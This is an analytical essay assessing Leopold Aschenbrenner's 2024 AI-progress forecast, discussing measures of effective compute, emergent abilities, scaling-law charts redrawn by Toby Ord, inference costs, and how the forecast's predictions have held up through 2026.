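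Mental age may be the wrong description of these models. It works for children because their abilities develop roughly together, so a child who can do calculus can almost certainly plan an afternoon. Language models' abilities don't develop together in this way. A preschooler will also learn what older pupils know, but GPT-2 didn't grow into GPT-3, which OpenAI trained as a new and larger model.

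Aschenbrenner admitted that GPT-4 was uneven, but he attributed most of its failures to "hobbling" and wrote that the raw intelligence was mostly there. This makes the label hard to test, because failures can be attributed to hobbling instead of counting against it. The label also fits poorly with the compute axis, which leaves out "unhobbling", the changes that remove these limits. GPT-2 was a raw model, while the GPT-4 that people used had been trained further to be a helpful assistant, so some of the rise from preschooler to high-schooler may come from changes the axis does not count.

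One largely sympathetic reviewer thought the high-schooler label might be too generous by about five orders of magnitude for long-term planning, though reasonable by some other measures. If the unit is task length, five orders of magnitude above GPT-4's four minutes is about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years. A teenager can make plans on that scale, so the estimate isn't absurd. The reviewer did not think the possible error ruined the forecast, because Aschenbrenner might also have overestimated the gap between a smart high-schooler and an assistant AI researcher.

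### OOMs of what?

The reviewer's five orders of magnitude need a unit, and critics have said the same of Aschenbrenner's. One complained that he used "OOMs" variously for compute, better algorithms and ability itself, and that the total was part of a story rather than a measurable quantity.

A defender replied that the essay defines its terms. Anyone with the right records can count the operations in a training run, and researchers can express the gains from algorithms and unhobbling as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. The defender agreed that this is a loose way to measure unhobbling, but said that a gain can be real even if it is hard to measure. The critic answered that the essay mostly uses the sum of compute, algorithmic gains and unhobbling, which can't be measured if any one of them can't be.

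The defender is right that effective compute has a definition and that the main chart's compute axis excludes unhobbling. But neither kind of OOM measures ability, and the essay defines no sense in which a model with ten times the effective compute is ten times as capable. Measuring the algorithmic part, which supplies 2 of the 5 OOMs in Aschenbrenner's best guess for 2027, is also less like counting operations than the defender's reply implies.

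### How much is a better algorithm worth?

To measure an algorithmic gain, researchers choose a score, find how much compute the old and new methods each need to reach it, and divide. The result is a single number only if it comes out the same for every score. Suppose that each additional step in score costs an old method 3 OOMs of compute and a new one only 2:

| Target score | Operations with the old method | Operations with the new method | Gain from the new method |
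|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 1 OOM |
| Medium | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ | 2 OOMs |
| High | 10²² | 10¹⁹ | 3 OOMs |

Real methods behave somewhat like this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares modern language models with an older design, the LSTM. At a score that a small Transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements the paper tested reduced the necessary compute by a factor of only about 7.9, or 0.9 OOM. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic progress might reduce it by a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues estimated that the necessary compute halves every eight months, which comes to almost 5 OOMs over the eleven years their data cover.

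Image recognition has the same problem. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a halving time of 9 months, compared with 16 in an earlier study, and attributes part of the difference to the earlier study's low target, the score of AlexNet, which tends to make progress look slower. The 9-month figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months, or 0.6 to 4.1 OOMs over four years.

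Aschenbrenner's own price comparisons show how much the choice of test matters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was 57 to 85 times cheaper to use than the original GPT-4. It roughly matched GPT-4 on MATH and GPQA, so the price of GPT-4's performance on those tests had fallen by a factor of at least 57. But on MMLU, a broad exam that relies more on knowledge, Flash scored about midway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its price can't be used to measure the same fall. Aschenbrenner warned that these are prices for running a model and may not reflect the cost of training one.

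If a better algorithm helps more at larger scale, the two parts of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic progress, are not independent. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from using the same algorithms with more compute. If growth in physical compute slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, although Aschenbrenner's method treats the two as separate trends.

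### The right log-log graph

Even a perfect measure of effective compute would not directly measure what models can do. A model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on particular tasks often stay near zero through several increases in model size and then rise sharply. Researchers call these jumps "emergent abilities". If they are common, the next tenfold increase in effective compute could improve models' abilities very little or a great deal.

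Aschenbrenner answered this worry in his footnote about finding "the right log-log graph". His example was OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which showed a consistent trend on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI plotted the mean log pass rate, which is the average of the logarithms of the model's success rates, rather than the percentage of problems solved.

He also cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argues that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss per token halves each time the model gets ten times larger. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the chance of getting a five-token answer entirely right is that number to the fifth power, or e^(−5 × loss).

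| Relative size of model | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number wrong out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The last column shows the models improving steadily as they get larger. On a test of 50 questions that gives credit only for perfect answers, however, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next smallest about one. A researcher who saw only those scores could easily conclude that neither model can do the task and that the ability appears suddenly in larger ones.

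The table also shows why the mean log pass rate forms a straight line. The natural logarithms of the "all five right" column are −8, −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, which are the losses multiplied by −5. Without the minus signs, they form a straight line on a log-log chart because the losses do, so in this example the "right" graph is the loss graph multiplied by five.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on longer answers jumped as model size increased when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the small models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

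They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that another researcher had listed appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that reconstruct images improved gradually, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

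Quanta Magazine reported that some scientists did not think this explanation fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. For example, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get an emergence score of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20 to 90 per cent.

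*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents the most direct challenge. It tracked how models performed on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, as their training progressed. It measured accuracy, the probability a model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. If that is right, ability on these exams doesn't follow a straight line even with continuous scoring, because a model can gain effective compute for some time without getting better at them.

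Schaeffer and colleagues claimed less than Aschenbrenner's footnote suggests. They wrote that language models may well have some emergent abilities, and that a researcher can create or remove a jump by choosing a different metric. The second point supports Aschenbrenner to the extent that a score can jump without a sudden improvement in the model. It should also make readers wary of anyone who keeps trying graphs until one shows a straight line.

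### When does choosing a metric choose the conclusion?

A smooth metric is a good forecasting tool if the forecaster converts the result back into the quantity that matters. Using only the three smallest models in the table, a forecaster could extrapolate the loss to 0.1 for the largest and predict that it would get 61 per cent of five-token answers entirely right. That prediction is informative because it could turn out to be wrong. Trying ten metrics after seeing all the results, then publishing the one that gives the straightest line, doesn't test a prediction.

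The right quantity to plot depends on how the output will be used. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about what a metric means for actual mastery of a task. If a program copies a bank account number with one wrong digit, the payment fails, so scoring the program by the number of correct digits would hide a real threshold. A draft translation with one wrong word is still useful, and scoring it as all or nothing would show a threshold where usefulness actually improves gradually.

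The choice of measure can change a forecast by years. The largest model in the table gets about 90 out of every 100 tokens right, so by that measure it has little room left to improve. But it would get an entire 100-token answer right only about once in 22,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need a loss of 0.007, which would take almost four more tenfold increases in size. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A system that can test its own work would do much better.

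An AI researcher's job includes tasks of both kinds. A rough list of ideas is useful even if most are bad, but a subtle bug can ruin a month-long experiment. Nobody has a formula that converts a mean log pass rate on short coding problems into the ability to do that job, so the straight line on OpenAI's graph cannot show how many more OOMs an AI would need to do it.

### Does ability have a unit?

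Newer charts replace the school labels with numerical scores, but equal steps in a score may not be equal steps in ability. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. If a score ranks models correctly, so do its square and its logarithm, but a trend that is straight in one of them curves in the others. The shape of the trend is therefore not evidence of how ability grows until someone can justify the scale.

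Of the common measures, the loss has the most exact definition and follows the most regular laws, but it least directly measures what people want to know. Halving a model's prediction error does not make it twice as good at research.

Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index with an equation of this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When α is 1, one more unit of capability can raise a score from 50 to 73 per cent, or from 88 to 95. These gains count as equal because of the S-shaped curve Epoch chose. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

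METR's time horizon has a natural zero and a familiar unit, the hour, but its formula is the same as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. Epoch therefore plots something like the logarithm of what METR reports, which largely explains why progress looks linear on Epoch's chart and exponential on METR's.

Treating hours as amounts of ability leads to odd conclusions. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had about two and a half times the horizon of Opus 4.5. If ability is proportional to the horizon, that one release was a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was an advance of 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Hours are also a strange unit for human ability, since a specialist may finish in an afternoon what takes a beginner weeks,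 but few people would call the specialist fifty times as intelligent.

Both measures may also exaggerate the speed-up of 2024, because a small gain in accuracy on each step can produce a large gain on tasks with many steps. If a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its score rises by five points on one-step tasks, but from 12 to 36 per cent on tasks with 20 steps that must all succeed. Steady improvement could therefore have looked like an acceleration if the models of 2024 were the first to make progress on multi-step tests. The equations allow for differences in difficulty, but METR fits one slope to short and long tasks alike, and Epoch has to estimate each test's slope from limited data.

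Some people conclude that general capability has no good vertical axis, which seems right if the axis is supposed to show how much more capable one model is than another. General ability is a mixture of skills, so any single number for it depends on how much weight each skill gets. Patients and hospitals can often tell good doctors from bad ones, even though there is no unit for being a good doctor.

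A forecaster needs only a quantity that has changed regularly in the past and a threshold that means something outside the chart. It makes no difference whether a model's horizon or the logarithm of its horizon measures "true" ability, because the horizon reaches 167 hours in the same month that its logarithm reaches the logarithm of 167. People used thermometers productively long before physicists could say what temperature was. The indices are also reasonably good at ranking models, since a model that does well on one demanding test usually does well on others.

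By this standard, the time horizon is a better axis than effective compute. A one-month horizon describes tasks that someone can give to a model and check, even if they are cleaner than most real work. The "AI researcher" label on Aschenbrenner's chart also describes work that people could check, but he had no observation linking that work to a particular level of effective compute. Effective compute could therefore have grown exactly along his line even if the label was several orders of magnitude too high or too low.

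## What do the charts look like when critics redraw them?

OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 with two scatter plots. The vertical axis of both shows o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and the horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale. In the left-hand plot, OpenAI spent the compute on reinforcement learning, and in the right-hand plot, on letting the finished model reason for longer. Both sets of points rise in a nearly straight line. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) captions them "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute".

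The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has written the most detailed criticism of these charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. The axis makes the growth in the resources used look smaller than it was, just as the logarithmic vertical axis on a chart of Moore's law does for the growth in what engineers achieved. A straight line on a Moore's law chart means spectacular progress, and Ord thinks many readers who are used to such charts interpret a straight line on a log-x chart the same way.

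### The o1 chart on a linear axis

OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes in its o1 charts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord judged that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. Over that range, longer reasoning raised o1's accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more training raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent.

If the right-hand plot were redrawn on a linear axis 90 millimetres wide, the line would become a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. The first 30 points of improvement, which took a tenfold increase in compute, would fit into the first 9 millimetres, and the next 30 would take up the other 81.

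The left-hand line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to produce the gain that longer reasoning produces with 100 times. That number depends heavily on how one reads the chart. If the line rises 33 points for each 100-fold increase, a 60-point gain would need about 4,300 times the compute, less than half of Ord's figure. A later OpenAI chart gives him some further support, showing accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

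A second chart with a logarithmic x-axis accompanied OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. It showed scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, against the cost per task. o3 scored far higher than o1, but its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 a task. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a person hired online would probably solve one for less than $5. No o1 result on the chart had the same cost as any o3 result, so a reader could not tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from higher spending. A few months later, Ord (2025) reported that the test's organisers had raised their estimate for o3's cheaper setting from $20 to $200 a task. He presumed that the expensive setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000.

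Ord also said he would be impressed if a new model's curve lay to the left of the old one, meaning that the same score had become cheaper. A steeper curve or a higher plateau would be better still, because extra compute would then raise the score further. In June 2025 he noted that ARC-AGI's organisers had started to publish curves that allow this comparison. The curves showed that the cost of achieving the same score with OpenAI's models had fallen by a factor of about 50 in the nine months since o1-preview, with little clear change in the shape of the curve.

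### How much compute halves the loss?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord made a similar argument about scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources used in training and a language model's loss. OpenAI researchers had published the best-known ones in 2020 as straight lines on log-log charts. For compute, the line is

L = A × C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, C is compute and A is a constant. If compute grows by a factor of m, the loss changes by a factor of m^(−0.05). To halve the loss, m must satisfy

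m^(−0.05) = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another millionfold increase. The original chart makes this hard to see because its logarithmic axes have different scales. The line runs from corner to corner, although compute varies over many orders of magnitude and the loss over only about half of one. If each order of magnitude took up 9 millimetres on both axes, the line would fall less than 3 millimetres over a width of 54.

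Ord's version puts compute on the vertical axis. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, which makes compute proportional to the twentieth power of accuracy:

| Increase in accuracy | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 38 times |
| 50% | 3,300 times |
| 100% | 1,050,000 times |

The curve stays close to the baseline for most of its length and then rises steeply. Ord calls this a paradox because people cite the same law as a reason to expect rapid progress. He thinks better algorithms do not remove the difficulty, because they reduce the compute needed for every level of accuracy by some factor but do not change the twentieth power in the law.

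One reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful. By the figures Ord uses, GPT-4 took 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Under the formula, this would lower the loss by only 35 per cent, yet GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph and GPT-4 beat most high-school students at their exams. Some of that improvement came from better algorithms and from training GPT-4 as an assistant, but the improvement is still far larger than a 35 per cent fall would suggest.

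The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. In Ord's example, loss falls from 6 to 3, which doubles his measure of accuracy. The corresponding probability of the right next token, e^(−loss), rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, a 20-fold improvement. That is still small for a millionfold increase, but it is ten times the gain on Ord's scale. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. A model close to the lowest possible loss may therefore have learned much more than its predecessor even if its loss is only slightly lower.

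The other reply is that progress can be fast over time even if the return on each dollar is poor, and Ord accepts that progress has been fast. He cites estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms add a further factor of three. A millionfold increase takes ten years at the fourfold rate, and about five and a half at the combined twelvefold rate. Ord also accepts that the effects of AI on the world "may scale much better" than the technical measures do.

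### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same diminishing returns as good news. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals "the log of the resources" used to train and run it. If so, each additional unit of intelligence takes a fixed multiple of the resources the last one took, such as ten times as much. Ord calls needing exponentially more resources for steady gains characteristic of brute force.

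Altman nevertheless saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially. He argued that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". The claim about value matters most. If the next unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last but is worth only three times as much, developers will soon be spending more than they earn. If it is worth thirty times as much, each step is a better investment than the one before. Altman offered no data to show which case is closer to the truth.

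Two discussions of Ord's essays consider whether value might grow that quickly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, in which case a thousand failed $100 queries would not be worth as much as the one that succeeded. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* pointed out that METR's time horizons might suggest the opposite, because at a constant human wage a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, but found this too simple to be plausible. Changing the axes can't settle the question, because none of these charts contains data on value.

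### Progress at a constant cost

Ord read costs off other people's charts, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected actual prices for *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running a test on each model by combining price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, recovered from the Internet Archive, with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on the test. They then redrew the usual chart of scores against dates with a separate line for the best model below each price.

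The lines with a price limit rose more slowly than the line without one on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. A price limit made much less difference on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. They also estimated the trend among cost-efficient models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The table shows what their estimates imply for a model that starts at 50 per cent.

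| Test | Score a year later if cost can rise | Score a year later at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% |
| AIME | 93% | 90% |

The figures for SWE-bench Verified come from only 13 data points, and the result for GPQA-Diamond depends on which models are counted. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, controlling for cost did not change the trend. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending when both were rising, so this does not refute the main result, but it weakens the claim that about half of the progress came from spending.

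Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can happen at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, a new record score costs ten times more to reach.

### The cost of an hour's work

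METR's time-horizon chart doesn't show what the models cost to run. Another METR chart plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent on a task, with both axes logarithmic. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord added diagonal lines of constant hourly cost to that chart. An hour here means an hour of the human work that the AI replaces.

METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most efficient, but $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, close to the longest it could manage. Each attempt at such a task cost about $525, compared with $180 for a person, and half of the attempts failed. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that METR's trend shows what is possible and that practical use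 will increasingly lag behind it.

He described his evidence as moderate and listed its weaknesses. The chart includes few models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR may have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1. He thought the true costs of those models could be several times lower.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes plotting AI cost as a fraction of human cost on the horizontal axis. Suppose an AI model does a one-hour task for $6 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $48. If a person would charge $120 for the first task and $960 for the second, both models cost 5 per cent as much as a person, so the trend is sustainable even though the AI's cost rose eightfold. According to the post, most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, though the data it uses to illustrate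 the idea are invented.

This chart is closely related to Ord's, because dividing his hourly cost by the human wage gives the fraction plotted here. The two sides disagree about whether that fraction has been rising, and METR could answer the question by publishing each model's costs alongside its release date.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects instead that Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, so his chart does not show how quickly a given ability becomes cheaper afterwards. Reaching 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months, or roughly fivefold per year. Epoch AI also advised caution about Ord's 10,000-fold estimate for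 reinforcement learning, because he took it from a few points on an unlabelled axis and a better training method could change the slope.

Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary widely. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were falling 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that list prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell by only about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A thousandfold fall would take less than three years at the first rate and more than thirteen at the second. Zhu's index covers models of every quality, whereas most of the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given standard. Zhu's data included too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's figure. They were also insufficient to show whether the cost of a completed task had fallen at all.

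A chart with money on one axis still needs a measure of ability on the other. When Zhu removed six tests that models might have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the distances between them did. The price index depends on those distances, so under two of three statistical methods the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 to 0.51, which is large relative to the headline estimate of 0.51.

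### The rhetoric of a linear axis

Linear axes can mislead as badly as logarithmic ones. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, for example, effective compute grows by 5 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and by another 5 by the end of 2027. The table shows how this forecast looks on three charts, each 90 millimetres high.

| Point | Effective compute (GPT-2 = 1) | Logarithmic chart to 2027 | Linear chart to GPT-4 | Linear chart to 2027 |
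|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1 | 0 mm | 0.0009 mm | less than the width of an atom |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 320 | 22.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.000003 mm |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 100,000 | 45 mm | 90 mm | 0.0009 mm |
| Forecast, end of 2025 | 83 million | 71 mm | off the chart | 0.7 mm |
| Forecast, end of 2026 | 910 million | 81 mm | off the chart | 8 mm |
| Forecast, end of 2027 | 10 billion | 90 mm | off the chart | 90 mm |

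The linear chart that ends with GPT-4 shows almost no growth until GPT-4, which is far above everything before it. On the one that ends in 2027, GPT-4 is about a hundredth of the thickness of a sheet of paper above the baseline, and nine-tenths of the growth comes in the final year. A sceptic could use this chart to argue that the forecast consists almost entirely of things that have not happened yet, while someone who wanted to frighten people could point to the near-vertical rise. Neither would learn anything new about AI from it because, as Kelly pointed out, the steep rise appears wherever the chart ends.

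A linear axis would also hide a slowdown here, as it did in Wyler's Swiss figures. If growth halved after 2025, to 0.5 OOM a year, the last three year-end points on a linear chart ending in 2027 would be at 9, 28 and 90 millimetres, and the curve would still look as if it were taking off. On the logarithmic chart, the line would visibly bend.

Ord's redrawn scaling law has the same weakness. On an accuracy axis that starts at zero, a quantity proportional to the twentieth power of accuracy makes 88 per cent of its rise in the last tenth of the axis, wherever the chart ends. His curve appears to shoot up once accuracy passes about 0.3, but if he had ended the chart at 0.25, it would have appeared to shoot up at about 0.225. The twentieth power is a real finding, and the formula printed on the original chart already included it.

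### Which redrawings add information?

Redrawing a chart adds information only if the result could have looked different. An exponential always curves sharply upward on a linear axis, and so does a scaling law with compute on the vertical axis. These charts can correct a reader who saw a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis and thought progress took little compute, but they provide no more evidence than the originals.

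With price limits, progress was considerably slower on GPQA-Diamond but only slightly slower on AIME, which nobody could have worked out from the scores and dates alone. The result of Drum's extension of Kurzweil's milestones wasn't fixed in advance either, because inventions might have kept up with the line. The same is true of replacing METR's 50 per cent horizons with 80 per cent ones, which might have grown at a different rate.

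Error bands also add information. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6. Their 90 per cent intervals, 145.3 to 148.5 and 142.6 to 147.3, overlap, so their order is doubtful, though a chart of the scores alone would show o3 clearly ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini, released about seven months before o3, has an interval of 133.0 to 138.0, well below both, so there is little doubt that scores rose. Fitting different curves to the same points is similarly useful because it shows whether their forecasts agree, and for METR's data they don't.

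OpenAI could have made its o1 chart more informative, without changing either axis, by printing the missing compute numbers along the bottom. Readers could then have multiplied the compute by its price to calculate the cost of each extra point of accuracy.

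## How have the 2024 extrapolations held up?

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast runs to the end of 2027, so as of early December 2026 it has about thirteen months left. Judging it fairly means checking separately whether compute kept growing and algorithms kept improving at the rates he extrapolated, whether AI models became as capable as he expected, and whether they can do an AI researcher's job.

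| Claim in the essay | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year | about 0.6 a year up to July 2025, no public estimates since | right until mid-2025, then unknown |
| Better algorithms add 0.5 OOM a year | estimates from 0.5 to 1.8 | probably met, poorly measured |
| Models soon master GPQA | 94 per cent, against about 80 for PhDs in their own field | right |
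| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | clearly in exams, less clearly at work | partly right |
| Chatbots become agents that work like colleagues by the end of 2027 | agents handle long, well-defined tasks and struggle with messy ones | open |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027 | AI speeds up research, mainly as an assistant | open, not yet true |

### Training compute

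OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The largest published estimate for a later model is about 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4. That is a 25-fold increase in 2.33 years, so the yearly rate is

log₁₀ 25 / 2.33 = 1.40 / 2.33 = 0.60 OOM

At Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the leading model of that month would have used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so Grok 4 was somewhat above his line. Both figures are outsiders' estimates. If their ratio is off by up to a factor of two, the true rate is between 0.47 and 0.73.

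Other companies did not keep up with xAI. An audit of the essay, published a year later using public data up to June 2025, found xAI's previous model, Grok 3, about 0.4 OOM above the line and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models 0.2 to 0.5 OOM below the line. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Aschenbrenner drew his line through OpenAI's models alone, and a line drawn that way would have turned down at GPT-5. According to *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter's 2025 assessment of the essay, Epoch AI attributed GPT-4.5's disappointing results to a shift of compute to post-training, the stages after pretraining, and expected training compute to return to its trend with GPT-6.

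The original chart showed only base models, but Grok 4 was also trained with reinforcement learning. The comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that xAI spent almost as much compute on this as on pretraining. If pretraining took half of the total, the growth rate for base models falls to 0.47 OOM a year, very close to Aschenbrenner's figure.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the training compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether the trend continued. At 0.6 OOM a year, the largest training run would have passed 100 times GPT-4's compute in about July 2026. It would reach nearly 800 times by the end of 2027, close to Aschenbrenner's best guess of 3 OOMs.

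### Algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress now differ widely. Researchers have estimated that the compute needed for a given result falls each year by a factor of about 3, about 6, or 16 to 60. The last column of the table adds four years of compute growth at 0.6 OOM a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | OOMs a year | OOMs in four years | Total with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.48 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
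| 6 times | 0.78 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 16 times | 1.20 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 60 times | 1.78 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

The lowest estimate nearly matches Aschenbrenner's best guess of 2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. The second is at the top of his range, and the other two are far above it.

The highest rates describe how quickly developers match a result that someone else has already achieved. Matching a result is easier than achieving it first, because a follower can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers.

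If those rates applied at the frontier, they would count against the essay's conclusion. At the rate of 16 times a year, effective compute would grow by 1.8 OOMs a year and gain 5 OOMs in 2.8 years. The jump that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027 would have been complete by the end of 2025, when no AI system could do a researcher's job. So either progress at the frontier is slower than that, or AGI takes more than one such jump.

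The 2025 audit arrived at about 0.55 OOM a year by a different method. It multiplied the published savings from better optimisers, from networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and from better training text, for a total gain of between 3.5 and 10 times. But it spread this gain over only the 15 months from GPT-4 to the essay. Over the 27 months from GPT-4 to June 2025, the same gain is 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year. A commenter also warned that many new optimisers promise large savings but few are adopted in big training runs. On the other hand, the audit leaves out any savings the companies kept secret.

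For unhobbling, the same author estimated 0.56 OOM a year and called the conversion heuristic and unrigorous. The audit concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year. That is a reasonable reading, but the audit's ranges (0.2 to 0.8 OOM a year for algorithms and 0.2 to 0.9 for unhobbling) fit much slower or faster progress about as well.

### What happened to base models?

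OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in late 2026, provides data for a more direct test of the main chart. It reports the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of OpenAI's base models when they predict text from the company's own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

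More effective compute should produce a lower loss, so the fall gives a rough idea of how much effective compute OpenAI gained. In the scaling law that Ord redrew, compute has to grow by the twentieth power of the factor by which the loss shrinks. From GPT-4 to the recent model, that is

(0.91 / 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 37

or about 1.6 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's line called for 3 to 4 by 2026. By the same conversion, effective compute grew by only about 0.2 OOM a year before the bend and has grown by about 1.7 a year since.

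These figures could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude, because the law comes from general text rather than OpenAI's code and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports Ord's suspicion that the bend may be an artefact. But he too sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If that is right, OpenAI's base models spent almost three years improving much more slowly than the essay's chart implied, and then improved faster than it implied.

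OpenAI attributes the loss's steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It expects new abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, which would take five or six months from 0.76 at the recent pace. It does not know what those abilities will be, so even an accurate forecast of the loss would not show whether the next model can do a researcher's job.

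### Did abilities rise as expected?

GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, was the clearest test of the essay's predictions. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60 per cent when Aschenbrenner wrote, and he expected models to master the test within "the next generation or two". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of the essay, reports 88.4 per cent for GPT-5 without tools and 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with extended reasoning. It says this took about 18 months, almost exactly as predicted. Aschenbrenner was right, though the scorecard is a little generous about his precision, since he predicted a number of generations, not months.

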